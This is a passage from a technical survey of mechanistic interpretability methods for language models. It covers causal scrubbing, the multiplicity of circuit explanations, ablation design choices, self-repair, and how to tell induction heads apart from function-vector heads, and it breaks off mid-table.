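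Some false hypotheses pass scrubbing. A hypothesis can pass because it is vague enough to fit several algorithms. "The network computes XOR from A and B", with no intermediate variables, passes whether the subtraction account or the two-case account is correct. Scrubbing also can't distinguish two features that always occur together in the data. If every long word in a dataset is also rare, and every rare word long, a hypothesis about rarity passes even if the network responds to length. A hypothesis can also pass because it leaves out components that lower the network's performance. If some heads suppress a guess that happens to be right on the test data, scrubbing them away improves performance, which can offset the performance lost to other errors in the hypothesis.

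Errors can also cancel across inputs. *Practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing*, a study of artificial graphs whose true structure was known, gives an example in which the task is XOR but the network repeats the first bit, so it is right half of the time. The false hypothesis is that only the second bit matters. Scrubbing swaps in other inputs with the same second bit, which makes the first bit random. The network is still right half of the time, so the hypothesis recovers 100 percent of its performance. Checking each input separately would expose the error, because the network was always right on 00 and 10 and always wrong on 01 and 11 before scrubbing, but is right half of the time on each afterwards. A discussion of the same study suggests letting an opponent choose the permitted swaps that do the most damage, which would also catch such cases.

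### What an exhaustive search found

Even a well-stated hypothesis may pass the same test as its rivals, and in a small enough network a researcher can count how many pass. Méloux and colleagues did this for the XOR network mentioned earlier. In one search, they ran every possible circuit on its own and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for every way to interpret each circuit's neurons as logic gates consistent with their activations, and found an average of 535.8 per circuit, or 45,543 in total. In the other search, they started with two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that could represent their variables. They found 159 minimal mappings with perfect interchange accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

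As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm search. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2 percent had exactly one mapping. Networks that learned several gates at once had fewer explanations, though the decline stopped being significant beyond four gates. Larger networks trained on richer tasks might therefore be less ambiguous than these, but a bigger network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones still had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

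These totals overstate the number of real rivals. The circuit search used a weak test, since an interpretation had to fit the recorded activations but not predict the effect of any intervention. The interchange test was much more selective. When Méloux and colleagues applied it to another XOR network of the same size, only four of the 56 formulas for XOR up to a certain depth passed. All four use "both" and "at least one" or their negations, so for that network the test seems to favour the subtraction account over the two-case account. Two of the four are also the same explanation, because "not both, and at least one" is logically identical to "not (both or neither)" and the two formulas map onto the same neurons with the 0s and 1s exchanged. Some ambiguity about location remains, because either of two neurons can represent "at least one".

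### Whether an explanation has to be unique

Méloux and colleagues discuss two responses to their results. The pragmatic one is to accept that an explanation needn't be unique. If it lets someone predict and control what the network does, it is good enough, and several explanations may be equally good. The other is to demand stricter criteria. Méloux and colleagues doubt that choosing the simplest explanation would be enough, because one extra node is a poor reason to reject a quite different explanation, and because simplicity didn't identify a single explanation in their experiments. They prefer to require that an explanation account for all of the network's internal states, give causal reasons for whatever it leaves out, and pass several kinds of test. They also allow that a unique explanation may be unattainable. Classical mechanics, for example, has Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations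 that posit different things but make identical predictions.

The pragmatic response concedes less than it seems to, because control requires correct predictions about interventions. Suppose someone wants to disable G1 in an XOR network by setting the variable it holds to 0. If the subtraction account is true, the network will then answer 0 to every input and be wrong on two of the four. If the two-case account is true, it will be wrong only on 10. Anyone planning this edit needs to know which account is true, even though both predict the unedited network perfectly. Two algorithms that agree on all the test data may also behave differently on new inputs. A unique explanation is unnecessary only when the remaining candidates agree about every input and intervention that matters for the purpose. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian meet this condition, but most of the XOR candidates have not been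 checked against it.

### When two circuits are not rivals

Under the definition in the first section, two circuits for one behaviour are incompatible if they put the same algorithm in different parts of the network. Circuits that differ don't always implement different algorithms, though researchers often take the difference as a sign that they do. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, extracted 75 circuits from five language models in the Pythia family. The task was always to continue a repeated sequence of words, as in the induction example. Only the words changed, with some prompts using rare words and others common ones.

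In the largest model, most of the apparent difference between the circuits for rare and common words came from the extraction procedure, not from the words. Circuits from different frequency bands shared on average 37 percent of their combined connections, and circuits extracted twice from the same band shared only 38 percent.

Makou and colleagues then tested whether the differences mattered. They added the connections found in only one band's circuit to the core shared by all the circuits and measured how much performance improved. The gain on other bands was 81 to 97 percent as large as the gain on the band the connections came from. Swapping activations between prompts from different bands gave an interchange accuracy of at least 0.94 in the four larger models. In those models, connections found in at least three of the five conditions recovered nearly all of the full circuit's accuracy.

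A negative result like this could mean that the tests can't detect real differences. To check, Makou and colleagues trained small transformers on a task in which the first token determined whether to copy an answer from the prompt or recall it from memory. In six of these models, ablations confirmed that the two rules depended on different components. The same procedure found circuits with much less overlap in these models, and connections specific to one rule did not help with the other. So the procedure can detect different mechanisms, at least when they are this distinct. It might still miss differences between token positions, or between features within a single component.

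Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, reached a less reassuring result with one model, GPT-2 small, and one task. The model has to complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to" with "Mary". Mahale varied seven choices an analyst has to make, including the type of ablation and the measure of success, and took every setting from published work. Of the 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a usable circuit. The median pair of circuits shared 4 percent of their connections, and agreement in what they did was close to chance. The most common circuits placed the behaviour mainly in early layers, and the next most common in late ones.

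Some of the disagreement between the two studies may come from poor circuits rather than rival mechanisms. Makou and colleagues varied the inputs and kept the analysis fixed, and in the four larger models all their circuits recovered at least 80 percent of the full model's accuracy. A third of Mahale's circuits contained only ten of the model's 32,491 connections, and circuits this small probably do not reproduce the behaviour. Still, we can't assume that two circuits are interchangeable without running each one on the inputs that produced the other.

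*Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) describes 30 recurrent networks that all track perfectly whether a sequence contains an odd or even number of 1s. The smallest group of units that carries the answer has two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen, and four in one. This difference in size does not by itself imply a different algorithm. Certifying a claim about the smallest group also takes many more measurements when the differences involved are small.

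Sun and Toneva test whether two networks share an algorithm without first specifying the algorithm. They make variants of each network by changing components outside its circuit, which should leave the algorithm intact. Then they check whether a network's internal representations are closer to those of its own variant or those of the other network. If both networks run the same algorithm, the variant and the other network should each be closer about half the time, which gives a score of 1. If the variant is always closer, the score is 0.

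On the John and Mary task, pairs of GPT-2 models had an average score of 0.73 and pairs of Pythia models had an average of 0.92, while pairs from different families averaged 0.13. This fits earlier findings that the two families use different circuits for the task. A few pairs from different families were more similar than expected, and Sun and Toneva could not explain why. The method also depends on having found the right circuit. If the circuit leaves out a component that matters, changing that component may also change the algorithm.

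### From a part that matters to what it does

The evidence for many proposed circuits and neuron groups shows only causal relevance, which Hu and colleagues distinguish from causal role. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, gives a clear case where showing causal relevance did not establish causal role. A small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, answered ten two-option questions about capital cities. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the right option by 27 percent, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. The result held for rephrased questions and for ten new ones.

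If these neurons store which city is the capital, pasting in their activations from a question about another country should disturb the answer. Yavuz tried this and it made almost no difference, because the neurons had nearly the same activations on every question. They seem to supply a steady signal that the model needs in order to answer, and there is no sign that they hold information about a particular city.

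A second experiment used two-step questions, such as one asking for the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. For each question, Yavuz pasted 12 neurons' activations from the simpler first step, whose answer in this example is France, into the full question. Across three models, this made the model prefer the intermediate answer to the right one in 28 of 32 cases. Activations from an unrelated two-step question also removed most of the preference for the right answer, so part of the effect was general disruption, and the result does not by itself show that the 12 neurons represent the intermediate answer.

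Yavuz also tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12 neurons. In 17 of the 28 cases, there were two subsets with no neurons in common, each of which could reverse the model's preference on its own. Intervening on one of them would show that it matters, but not whether the model normally depends on both.

Distinguishing such possibilities often requires a combination of interventions. Hu and colleagues describe an experiment in which neurons in both halves of a motor area were active while mice prepared a movement. Each half might sustain its own activity, both might hold the same plan redundantly, or each might need the other. When researchers briefly silenced one half, its activity pattern was displaced but soon recovered. When they silenced both halves, the pattern had not recovered by the end of the waiting period. Either half could therefore maintain the plan and help restore it in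 the other. Silencing only one half would not have shown whether it recovered by itself or with help from the other.

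## Designing an ablation

Silencing one half of the mouse's motor area gave a different result from silencing both, and the results of ablating a neural network depend just as much on the design. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) compared seven earlier studies of language models and found that no two had used the same ablation method. Planning an ablation means deciding what to remove, what to put in its place, what to measure, and what to compare the result with. Any of these decisions can change which of two rival explanations the results appear to support.

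### What to remove

The claim under test determines what to remove. Suppose the claim is that an early head passes the position of a name to one particular later head. Ablating the early head's whole output is too broad a test, because every later component receives the change. A better test ablates only the connection, by replacing the early head's output just in the sum that the later head receives. Miller and colleagues recommend this method for circuits defined by their connections, and recommend ablating only at specific token positions if the circuit specifies them. Researchers can also ablate a single path from input to output, but the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers.

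To remove a unit-length direction φ from an activation vector h, the researcher replaces h with h − (φᵀh)φ. This sets the component of h along φ to zero and leaves the components orthogonal to φ unchanged. Adding cφ afterwards sets the component along φ to c instead, which may be better if zero is an unusual value for that component.

### What to put in its place

Ablating a component means replacing its output with another value. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) compares the usual choices. Let A(x) be the component's output on input x, M(x) the network's normal output, and M(x, a) the network's output on x when a replaces A(x).

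| Ablation | Replacement for A(x) | Information it destroys |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | All of it, including what is the same on every input |
| Mean | The average of A over a dataset | Whatever varies within the dataset |
| Resample | A(x′), for a random other input x′ | The same, but it adds information about x′ |
| Counterfactual | A(x*), where x* is x with the relevant detail changed | Mainly that detail |
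| Optimal | The constant a* that minimises the average loss between M(x, a) and M(x) | Whatever varies within the dataset |

A hypothetical neuron shows how much the choice of replacement value matters. Its activation is 11 on true statements and 9 on false ones. A later step subtracts 10, and the network answers True if the result is positive and False if it is negative. Zero ablation makes the result −10 on every input, ten times the usual −1 for false statements, so the network always answers False. It still gets every false statement right, so a researcher might wrongly conclude that the neuron matters only for true ones. Mean ablation sets the activation to 10, which gives no evidence either way. This value never normally occurs either, but it lies between two that do. Resampling always uses a value that normally occurs, 9 or 11, but half of the time it is evidence for the wrong answer.

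Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all these replacements on one scale. They pair each statement with a version that has the opposite answer, and define the dose of a replacement value v as

λ = 2(m − v)/Δ

where m is the midpoint of the component's two activations and Δ is its activation on the partner minus its activation on the statement itself. A dose of 1 leaves the component as it was, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 reverses it. For the made-up neuron, zero ablation is a dose of −10 on true statements and +10 on false ones. Mean ablation is close to neutral on average in real models, but not for every pair, because the formula divides by Δ and pairs with a small difference get a large dose. The researcher therefore has no control over the dose unless they set it deliberately.

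Li and Janson distinguish two ways in which a replacement can harm performance. It can delete information the network needs, or it can "spoof" later components by giving them information that is false or conflicts with everything else they receive. Only the first kind indicates what the component contributes. Optimal ablation, which uses the best constant as the replacement, is meant to minimize the second. No input-independent replacement can do less damage on average, because a random replacement is a mixture of constants and none of them beats the best one.

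When GPT-2 small completed the sentence about John and Mary, optimal ablation of the median component caused 11 percent as much loss as zero ablation, 33 percent as much as mean ablation and 18 percent as much as resampling. Most of the damage from the standard methods therefore came from spoofing. But optimal ablation requires fitting the constant by gradient descent, and even the best constant may slightly distort the computation in later components.

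The choice of replacement also partly defines the task. Miller and colleagues studied a tiny transformer that had been compiled from a known program. The model outputs the proportion of characters so far that are x. One of its connections supplies only the position of each token, which is the same for every input. Zero ablation removes this information and makes the connection appear necessary, while resampling replaces it with an identical copy, so the connection appears irrelevant. Researchers who disagree about whether the connection belongs in the circuit may only disagree about whether tracking position is part of the task.

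### What to measure

Language models give every possible next token a raw score, called a *logit*, before converting the scores into probabilities. Many studies measure the margin between the logit of the right answer and that of a particular wrong one. This margin can reveal damage that accuracy misses, because accuracy doesn't change until the wrong answer overtakes the right one. But the margin leaves out all other tokens, so a model could keep the same margin between "Mary" and "John" while giving "the" a higher logit than both.

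Researchers often have to measure something inside the network to decide between rival explanations. Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025), in *A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models*, gave models sequences in which the same token had different successors in different contexts. They studied a previous-token head in Qwen2.5-1.5B and an induction head in the next layer. If the first head only supplied the identity of the previous token, ablating it should have stopped the induction head from finding successors. Instead, the induction head still attended mostly to successors but almost completely lost its ability to pick those from the right context. This favours the account in which the first head also supplies information about context. Accuracy alone could hardly have separated the two accounts, since it should fall under both.

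### What to compare with

Removing any large part of a network tends to harm it, so a drop in performance means little without a control. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, compare each circuit with a random set of components outside it, with the same number of attention heads and the same number of MLP blocks. Their measure is

necessity = (accuracy without the control set − accuracy without the circuit) / intact accuracy

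If a model scores 80 percent intact, 70 percent without the control set and 20 percent without the circuit, the circuit's necessity is (70 − 20)/80, or about 0.63.

Saanum and colleagues used a similar control. When they set the outputs of all induction heads to zero, the performance of the two smaller of their three main models fell to chance. Zeroing the same number of randomly chosen heads of other kinds did little or no harm. This is good evidence that induction heads matter for the task, but the two groups may have differed in other ways besides function. Heads in some layers have larger outputs or more components downstream, so removing them may do more damage regardless of their function. A better control also matches the layers and the size of the change, for example the average distance between each head's normal output and its replacement. It should use many random sets, because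 any one set may be unusual.

Even if ablating a circuit does clearly more damage than ablating random components, the circuit may not be specific to its task. Li and Subramani tested for this by extracting circuits for six tasks in five models and ablating each task's circuit on the other tasks. They used two extraction methods, both of which estimate every component's importance without testing each one separately. With the first method, ablating a task's own circuit of attention heads and MLP blocks reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit. For circuits of individual neurons, the gap was 29.4 points. The coarser circuits largely consisted of the same MLP blocks, which probably do work that every task requires. A researcher who claims that a circuit performs addition, and not just that addition needs it, should therefore also ablate it on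 unrelated tasks.

### Necessity and sufficiency

The tests so far remove a part and keep the rest, so they test whether the part is *necessary*. A test of *sufficiency* does the reverse, removing everything except the part. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses mean ablation for both tests and the following score:

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m is the measure of performance, M is the full model, C is the circuit on its own, and ∅ is the model with every component ablated. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1. Replacing C with the model without the circuit gives a second score, completeness, which should be 0. Suppose m is the margin, and it is 3 in the full model, 0 with everything ablated, 2.7 with only the circuit and 1.5 with everything but the circuit. Faithfulness is then 0.9, but completeness is 0.5, because half of the margin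 remains without the circuit.

Failing the sufficiency test is evidence that the circuit lacks something the behaviour needs, while failing the necessity test is evidence that the network has another way to produce the behaviour. The circuit in this example nearly passes the sufficiency test and clearly fails the necessity test, so a rival account that places the behaviour somewhere else could also be true.

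Some researchers test sufficiency by running the network on a corrupted input and restoring only the circuit's activations from a clean run. Miller and colleagues point out that this is a weaker test, because the restored information can spread through connections outside the circuit.

### Removing two parts together

Suppose a network answers 90 percent of questions correctly when intact, 88 percent without component A, 87 percent without component B, and 40 percent with both removed.

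| | B intact | B removed |
|---|---|---|
| A intact | 90 | 87 |
| A removed | 88 | 40 |

Someone who ablated one component at a time, and ignored drops of less than five points, would clear both A and B. If their effects simply added up, removing both would cost 2 + 3 = 5 points. It actually costs 50. The *interaction* is the difference:

interaction = joint drop − drop without A − drop without B = 50 − 2 − 3 = 45 points

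Four simple accounts of the two components make different predictions about these ablations:

| Account | Without A | Without B | Without both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only A matters | Large drop | No drop | Large drop |
| Only B matters | No drop | Large drop | Large drop |
| The network needs both | Large drop | Large drop | Large drop |
| Either one is enough | Little or no drop | Little or no drop | Large drop |

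Only the last account fits the results. The joint ablation was essential, because the two single ablations would have given the same results if neither component mattered.

Two components can interact in their effect on accuracy even when neither replaces the other. Suppose the margin on some question is 2.5 and each component contributes 1.5 of it. Removing one leaves a margin of 1, and the answer is still right. Removing both leaves −0.5, and the answer is wrong. The interaction in accuracy is large here, even though the effects on the margin add up exactly, so the interaction in the margin is worth computing too.

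The size of a component's effect also depends on whether the researcher damages a working network or repairs a damaged one. In the first table, removing A from the intact network lowers accuracy by 2 points, but restoring A when both parts are missing raises it from 40 to 87, a gain of 47. The 45-point difference between these measurements is again the interaction. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) proves that the difference equals the interaction in general when the second part is everything in the model that bypasses the component.

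They also measured how much the two methods disagree about which heads matter. When the clean and corrupted prompts differed in a single word, the two rankings of GPT-2 small's heads had a correlation of 0.996. On the John and Mary task with three unrelated names in the corrupted prompt, the correlation was 0.51 in GPT-2 small and 0.15 in the larger GPT-2 medium. Neither ranking is safe to rely on alone, because damaging a working network misses heads that others can replace, and repairing a damaged one misses heads that work only when others are active.

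GPT-2 small has 144 heads and therefore 10,296 pairs of heads, and larger groups soon become too numerous to test. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) avoid testing most of these groups by starting from heads already known to matter. They ablate those heads, then measure how much this increases the effect of ablating each remaining head. In the example, removing B lowers the score by 3 points when A is present and by 48 when A has already been removed.

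Researchers tested the method on three heads in GPT-2 small called name movers, which copy the right name to the output. Ablating all three reduced the margin only from 2.57 to 2.29. Earlier researchers had identified eight backup heads, and ablating these together with the name movers did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects. The new method ranked a backup head above another head about 94 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for single ablations.

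To test whether any serious damage would make the backups matter more, Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 closest to the name movers in depth, in harm to the task and in how far their removal shifted the model's output. When they ablated these sets, the method ranked the backups no better than chance. The backups' importance therefore grows in response to the loss of the name movers in particular.

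### Compensation inside a fixed network

*The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported that ablating one attention layer of a language model causes another layer to compensate, even in models trained without dropout (randomly switching off units during training). *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) measured this compensation for single heads on ordinary text. A head's direct effect is the amount its own output adds to the correct token's logit. If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, later parts of the network have made up for the other 0.3.

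Rushing and Nanda found such compensation in several model families, but it was incomplete and irregular. It varied greatly from token to token for the same head, and sometimes exceeded the original effect, so ablating the head improved the prediction. They concluded that it probably has no single explanation, and identified two sources.

Normalisation, which divides the residual stream by its overall size, can offset part of the effect of removing a head. Removing a head often shrinks the stream, so dividing by its size makes everything that remains larger. If the stream shrinks by about 2 percent, a logit of 15 rises by about 0.3, even though no later component has responded to the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimated that normalisation could offset around 30 percent of a head's direct effect, though they called the figure rough. Zero ablation changed the stream's size the most, which is another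 reason to avoid it.

The other source is erasure. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Ablating the head also stops the neuron from subtracting, so the logit falls by only 0.3.

Ahmad and colleagues argue that the same principle explains most compensation. They had four models judge statements true or false, and found one or two neurons in each, the core, that carried over half of the effect on the verdict. By varying the dose to the core, they found that the contribution of a later component was roughly a straight line:

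contribution = own + γλ

With own = 1 and γ = −2, a component contributes −1 in the intact model (λ = 1), 0 when the core's signal is at half strength, and +1 when the signal is gone. Ahmad and colleagues call it a counterweight because it already opposes the core in the intact model. A switch would stay at −1 until the signal fell below some level. An ordinary ablation tests only the intact model and the model without the core's signal, so the counterweight appears to have switched on to replace the core.

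Of the 81 later components tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the contributions at two intermediate doses with a median error of 9 percent of each component's range. This is fairly strong evidence against a switch, though another smooth curve might fit just as well. The evidence comes from one task and from components chosen because they promote or suppress words related to truth.

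Ahmad and colleagues found that normalisation explained at most 4.5 percent of the compensation they checked. This does not refute the 30 percent that Rushing and Nanda reported earlier, because the interventions differed. Rushing and Nanda replaced the outputs of whole heads, whereas Ahmad and colleagues reversed a signal, which does not necessarily shrink the residual stream.

The backup heads in GPT-2 small also seem to be active before any ablation. Gong and colleagues measured them adding 0.57 to the margin in the intact model and 1.68 after the name movers were removed, though they describe the backups as dormant. To test whether this increase protects the behaviour, they removed the name movers and held the backups at their normal outputs. The margin fell by a further 0.57. Holding a later component fixed lets a researcher measure how much of the compensation passes through it.

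Hu and colleagues compare self-repair with the zebra finch experiments. Ablating a part is like suddenly silencing the birds' brain region, because the remaining weights cannot adapt. Retraining the network without the part is closer to permanently damaging the region, after which the birds' song recovered.

### How much circuit scores depend on the method

"Interpretability in the Wild" used mean ablation on whole heads at specified token positions and reported that its circuit for the John and Mary task recovered 87 percent of GPT-2 small's margin. Miller and colleagues tested the same circuit with different ablation methods. Ablating connections instead of whole heads raised the median score to well over 100 percent, meaning that the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did. Scores were lower with resampling than with mean ablation, and lower when every token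 position was ablated instead of only the specified ones. Some combinations of these choices produced scores below zero.

The order of averaging mattered too. Suppose the full model has margins of 4 and 0.1 on two prompts, and the circuit has margins of 3 and 0.5. Dividing the circuit's average margin by the model's gives 85 percent. Computing a percentage for each prompt first gives 75 and 500 percent, which average to 288 percent. Miller and colleagues found the same pattern in real data, where a few prompts scored tens of thousands of percent. The circuit reproduced the model's behaviour fairly well on average but not on many individual prompts, so a study should report the spread of scores as well as the mean.

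Granularity can have an even larger effect. Makou and colleagues evaluated their circuits once with only the selected connections intact and once with every connection leaving a selected component intact. The second evaluation raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points because it kept many connections outside the circuit. The method used to find a circuit also matters. Li and Subramani used two methods on the same task and found circuits of attention heads and MLP blocks that shared only 23 percent of their combined components. The circuits that one of these methods found for two different tasks shared 56 percent.

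An ablation method can give higher scores and still be a worse test. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes early experiments in which good scores were much easier to reach by swapping in activations from other inputs than by mean ablation, but the resulting circuits were less complete. Mean ablation is in turn easier to pass than causal scrubbing, which lets an irrelevant component take any value it has on ordinary text.

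Some effects are so large that the choice of replacement hardly matters. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studies prompts in which every sum is one too high, such as 1 + 1 = 3, and the model has to continue the pattern. Ablating a group of heads made the model return to ordinary addition on every question, whether the replacement was zero, a mean or a value specific to each prompt. But the choice can easily decide which of two rival circuits ranks higher when their scores are within a few points of each other, so researchers should choose the method before seeing the scores and check whether a different replacement changes the ranking.

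## Separating two mechanisms that overlap

A researcher can test which of two groups of attention heads produces a behaviour by ablating each group and comparing how much the behaviour degrades. This comparison is confounded if heads that score highly for one mechanism also tend to score highly for the other, because each ablation then removes parts of both mechanisms. Researchers faced this problem when they tested whether in-context learning depends mainly on induction heads or on *function-vector heads*, whose outputs carry a compact representation of the task shown in the prompt.

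### The original case for induction heads

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, proposed that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in large transformers. They measured in-context learning by how much lower a model's loss is on the 500th token of a text than on the 50th. The loss on a token is −ln p nats, where p is the probability the model gave to that token. In models with two or more layers, this difference rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 nats during a short period early in training, when induction heads also formed. A difference of 0.4 nats means that the model typically gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50.

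One-layer models, which cannot normally form induction heads, never learned much from context. When Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that a single layer could match on the previous token, one-layer models became able to learn from context too.

The strongest evidence came from small attention-only models, where ablations removed almost all in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues did not ablate their largest models, and they rated the evidence for their main claim there as correlational. They also warned that models might learn to combine heads across layers at that point in training, and that this could produce both induction heads and other sources of in-context learning at the same time.

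Some induction heads in a 13-billion-parameter model did more than copy. One prompt labelled pairs of words by category, such as a month with an animal or a colour with a fruit, and one head attended mostly to earlier pairs of the right category. Olsson and colleagues took such cases as a sign that induction heads could support in-context learning in general. But these cases mean that a head can pass the test for induction and be useful for another reason.

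### Scoring every head twice

Two groups, Todd et al. and Hendel et al., later described function vectors. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with function vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters: seven Pythia models, four GPT-2 models and one Llama 2 model.

For the induction score, they gave each model 50 random tokens followed by the same 50 tokens again. A head's score is the average share of attention that it pays, from each token in the second copy, to the token that came next in the first copy. The function-vector score takes three steps:

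1. Average the head's output over many prompts that show a task correctly, for example with ten pairs of countries and capitals.
2. Shuffle the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer shows the task.
3. Replace the head's output on the shuffled prompt with the average from step 1, and measure how much more strongly the model favours the right answer.

The induction score measures where a head attends in meaningless text, whereas the function-vector score measures a head's effect on the kind of task being studied. Testing heads on the same tasks used to score them would have favoured function-vector heads, so Yin and Steinhardt scored heads on 26 tasks and measured the effects of ablation on 19 others. This removes any advantage on particular tasks, but the function-vector score is still closer to the final outcome than the induction score is.

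They then compared the top 2 percent of heads on each score. In seven models the two sets had no heads in common, and in the other five the overlap was 5 to 15 percent. In a model with 1,024 heads, the top 2 percent is about 20 heads, so a 5 to 15 percent overlap is one to three heads.

The two scores were nevertheless correlated. In most models, the top function-vector heads scored around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and the top induction heads scored about as high for function vectors. In a model with 1,024 heads, a head at the 92nd percentile for induction ranks about 80th, which is well outside the top 20, but ablating the top 10 percent of induction heads would still remove it.

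### Ablation with exclusion

Yin and Steinhardt first mean-ablated heads in order of their scores. Removing function-vector heads reduced few-shot accuracy (accuracy on new cases after a few examples in the prompt) more than removing induction heads did, and removing induction heads reduced it more than removing random heads. As they removed more heads, the effects of ablating function-vector heads and induction heads became more similar, but this was hard to interpret because the two sets also overlapped more.

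They therefore repeated the experiment with exclusion. To test induction heads, the procedure is:

1. Mark the top 2 percent of heads by function-vector score as protected.
2. Go down the induction ranking, skipping protected heads, until the list has the required number.
3. Ablate the heads on the list and measure few-shot accuracy.
4. Compare the result with the intact model and with a model that has lost the same number of random heads.

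Yin and Steinhardt tested induction heads by removing them while keeping the top 2 percent of function-vector heads. They tested function-vector heads by removing them while keeping the top 2 percent of induction heads. In both tests, they removed between 1 and 20 percent of all heads.

With function-vector heads excluded from the ablation, removing induction heads from models with more than a billion parameters now did about as little damage as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads still reduced accuracy substantially, even with the top induction heads left in place. Most of the damage in the first experiment therefore seems to have come from heads that scored well on both measures. Earlier studies that ablated induction heads without this control may have attributed the effects of function vectors to induction.

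The random baseline is an imperfect match for the induction ablation. The random heads seem to come from the whole network. If so, removing 20 percent of heads in a model with 1,024 also removes about four of the 20 best function-vector heads, while the induction ablation removes none. Equal damage therefore does not prove that induction heads contribute nothing. A closer control would draw random heads only from outside the protected set.

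### Two outcomes with one name

Exclusion deals with correlated candidates, but the earlier studies also measured different things. Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning as the difference in loss between two positions in ordinary text, while most other researchers use the term to mean doing a new task from a few examples. Olsson and colleagues noted both meanings and chose the first because it was more general.

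Yin and Steinhardt measured both the loss difference and few-shot accuracy after ablation with exclusion. In models above 345 million parameters, removing induction heads reduced the loss difference more than removing function-vector heads did, but few-shot accuracy fell more when function-vector heads were removed. They conclude that the choice of measure explains most of the disagreement with earlier work, and recommend calling the loss measure "token-loss difference". Reporting each outcome under its own name would help avoid this confusion.

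It makes sense that the two outcomes depend on different heads. Ordinary text often repeats names and phrases, which induction heads can copy. When the task is to name a country's capital, the answer is usually not in the prompt, so literal copying cannot supply it.

Token-loss difference can also hide damage, as these invented figures show:

| | Loss at token 50 | Loss at token 500 | Difference |
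|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 3.00 | 2.60 | 0.40 |
| Without group X | 3.30 | 2.90 | 0.40 |
| Without group Y | 3.05 | 2.80 | 0.25 |

Removing X does more harm at both positions, but only removing Y changes the difference between them. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern, using ablation with exclusion on three models with 3-billion-parameter designs. After the first few tokens, the harm from removing function-vector heads was roughly constant across positions, so it mostly cancelled out of the difference. The harm from removing induction heads grew with position. In the standard model, function-vector heads mattered more even for late tokens, so a larger effect on token-loss difference does not mean that induction heads matter more for predicting those tokens.

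### Size and layer

Model size is another confound. Olsson and colleagues ablated heads only in small models. In the smallest model that Yin and Steinhardt tested, with 70 million parameters, the two kinds of head had similar effects on few-shot accuracy, but function-vector heads became relatively more important as models grew. A conclusion that is correct for small models could therefore be wrong for large ones. Researchers can address this by repeating the comparison at several sizes and limiting their conclusions to those sizes.

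Even this leaves some uncertainty, because the top 2 percent is a single head in the smallest Pythia model and 24 heads in the largest GPT-2. Training also matters at a fixed size. Kapl and colleagues compared a standard model with one grown during training by copying its layers and one that applies a block of layers twice. Removing larger numbers of induction heads reduced few-shot performance more in the latter two models than in the standard one. In all three, function-vector heads still mattered more than induction heads for few-shot performance.

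A head's layer can also confound the comparison. Saldaña Ulloa (2026), in *Reading Without a Reader*, removed the highest-scoring induction head from each of eight small models and measured how well they could still continue a repeated sequence. In three models the damage clearly exceeded that from 24 random heads, but in the GPT-2 family the effect was weak or not significant. Removing the MLP block in the same layer did about as much harm as removing the head or more. In Pythia-70M, the copying score fell by 2.16 without the MLP block and by 1.41 without the head.

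This result shows that damage to copying is not specific to attention, and that the layer itself may be sensitive. It does not show that the head is unimportant, because an MLP block is much larger than one attention head. Comparing the head with random heads from across the network cannot rule out layer sensitivity. That sensitivity could affect the comparison between induction heads and function-vector heads, because function-vector heads tend to be in slightly deeper layers.

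The remedy is again to match the controls by layer. Yin and Steinhardt tried ablating random heads from one chosen layer, but a layer of Pythia-6.9B has only 32 heads, about 3 percent of the total, so larger ablations had to include heads from other layers. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) matched each head they ablated in Llama3-70B with a control head from the same layer, the one with the lowest score for the function under test. The probability of the right answer soon fell to zero in the main condition, but in the control it did so only after almost all the heads were ablated. Choosing the least relevant heads exaggerates the contrast, however, so random heads from the same layer would be a fairer control.

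### What exclusion leaves out

Exclusion leaves out the heads that do both jobs, so it measures the contribution of the heads that do only one job, but not that of the heads that do both. Suppose a model answers 80 percent of questions correctly. Some of its heads only perform induction, some only carry function vectors, and some do both. For simplicity, assume the effects of removing them add up.

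| Heads removed | Accuracy (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Induction only | 78 | 2 |
| Function vector only | 70 | 10 |
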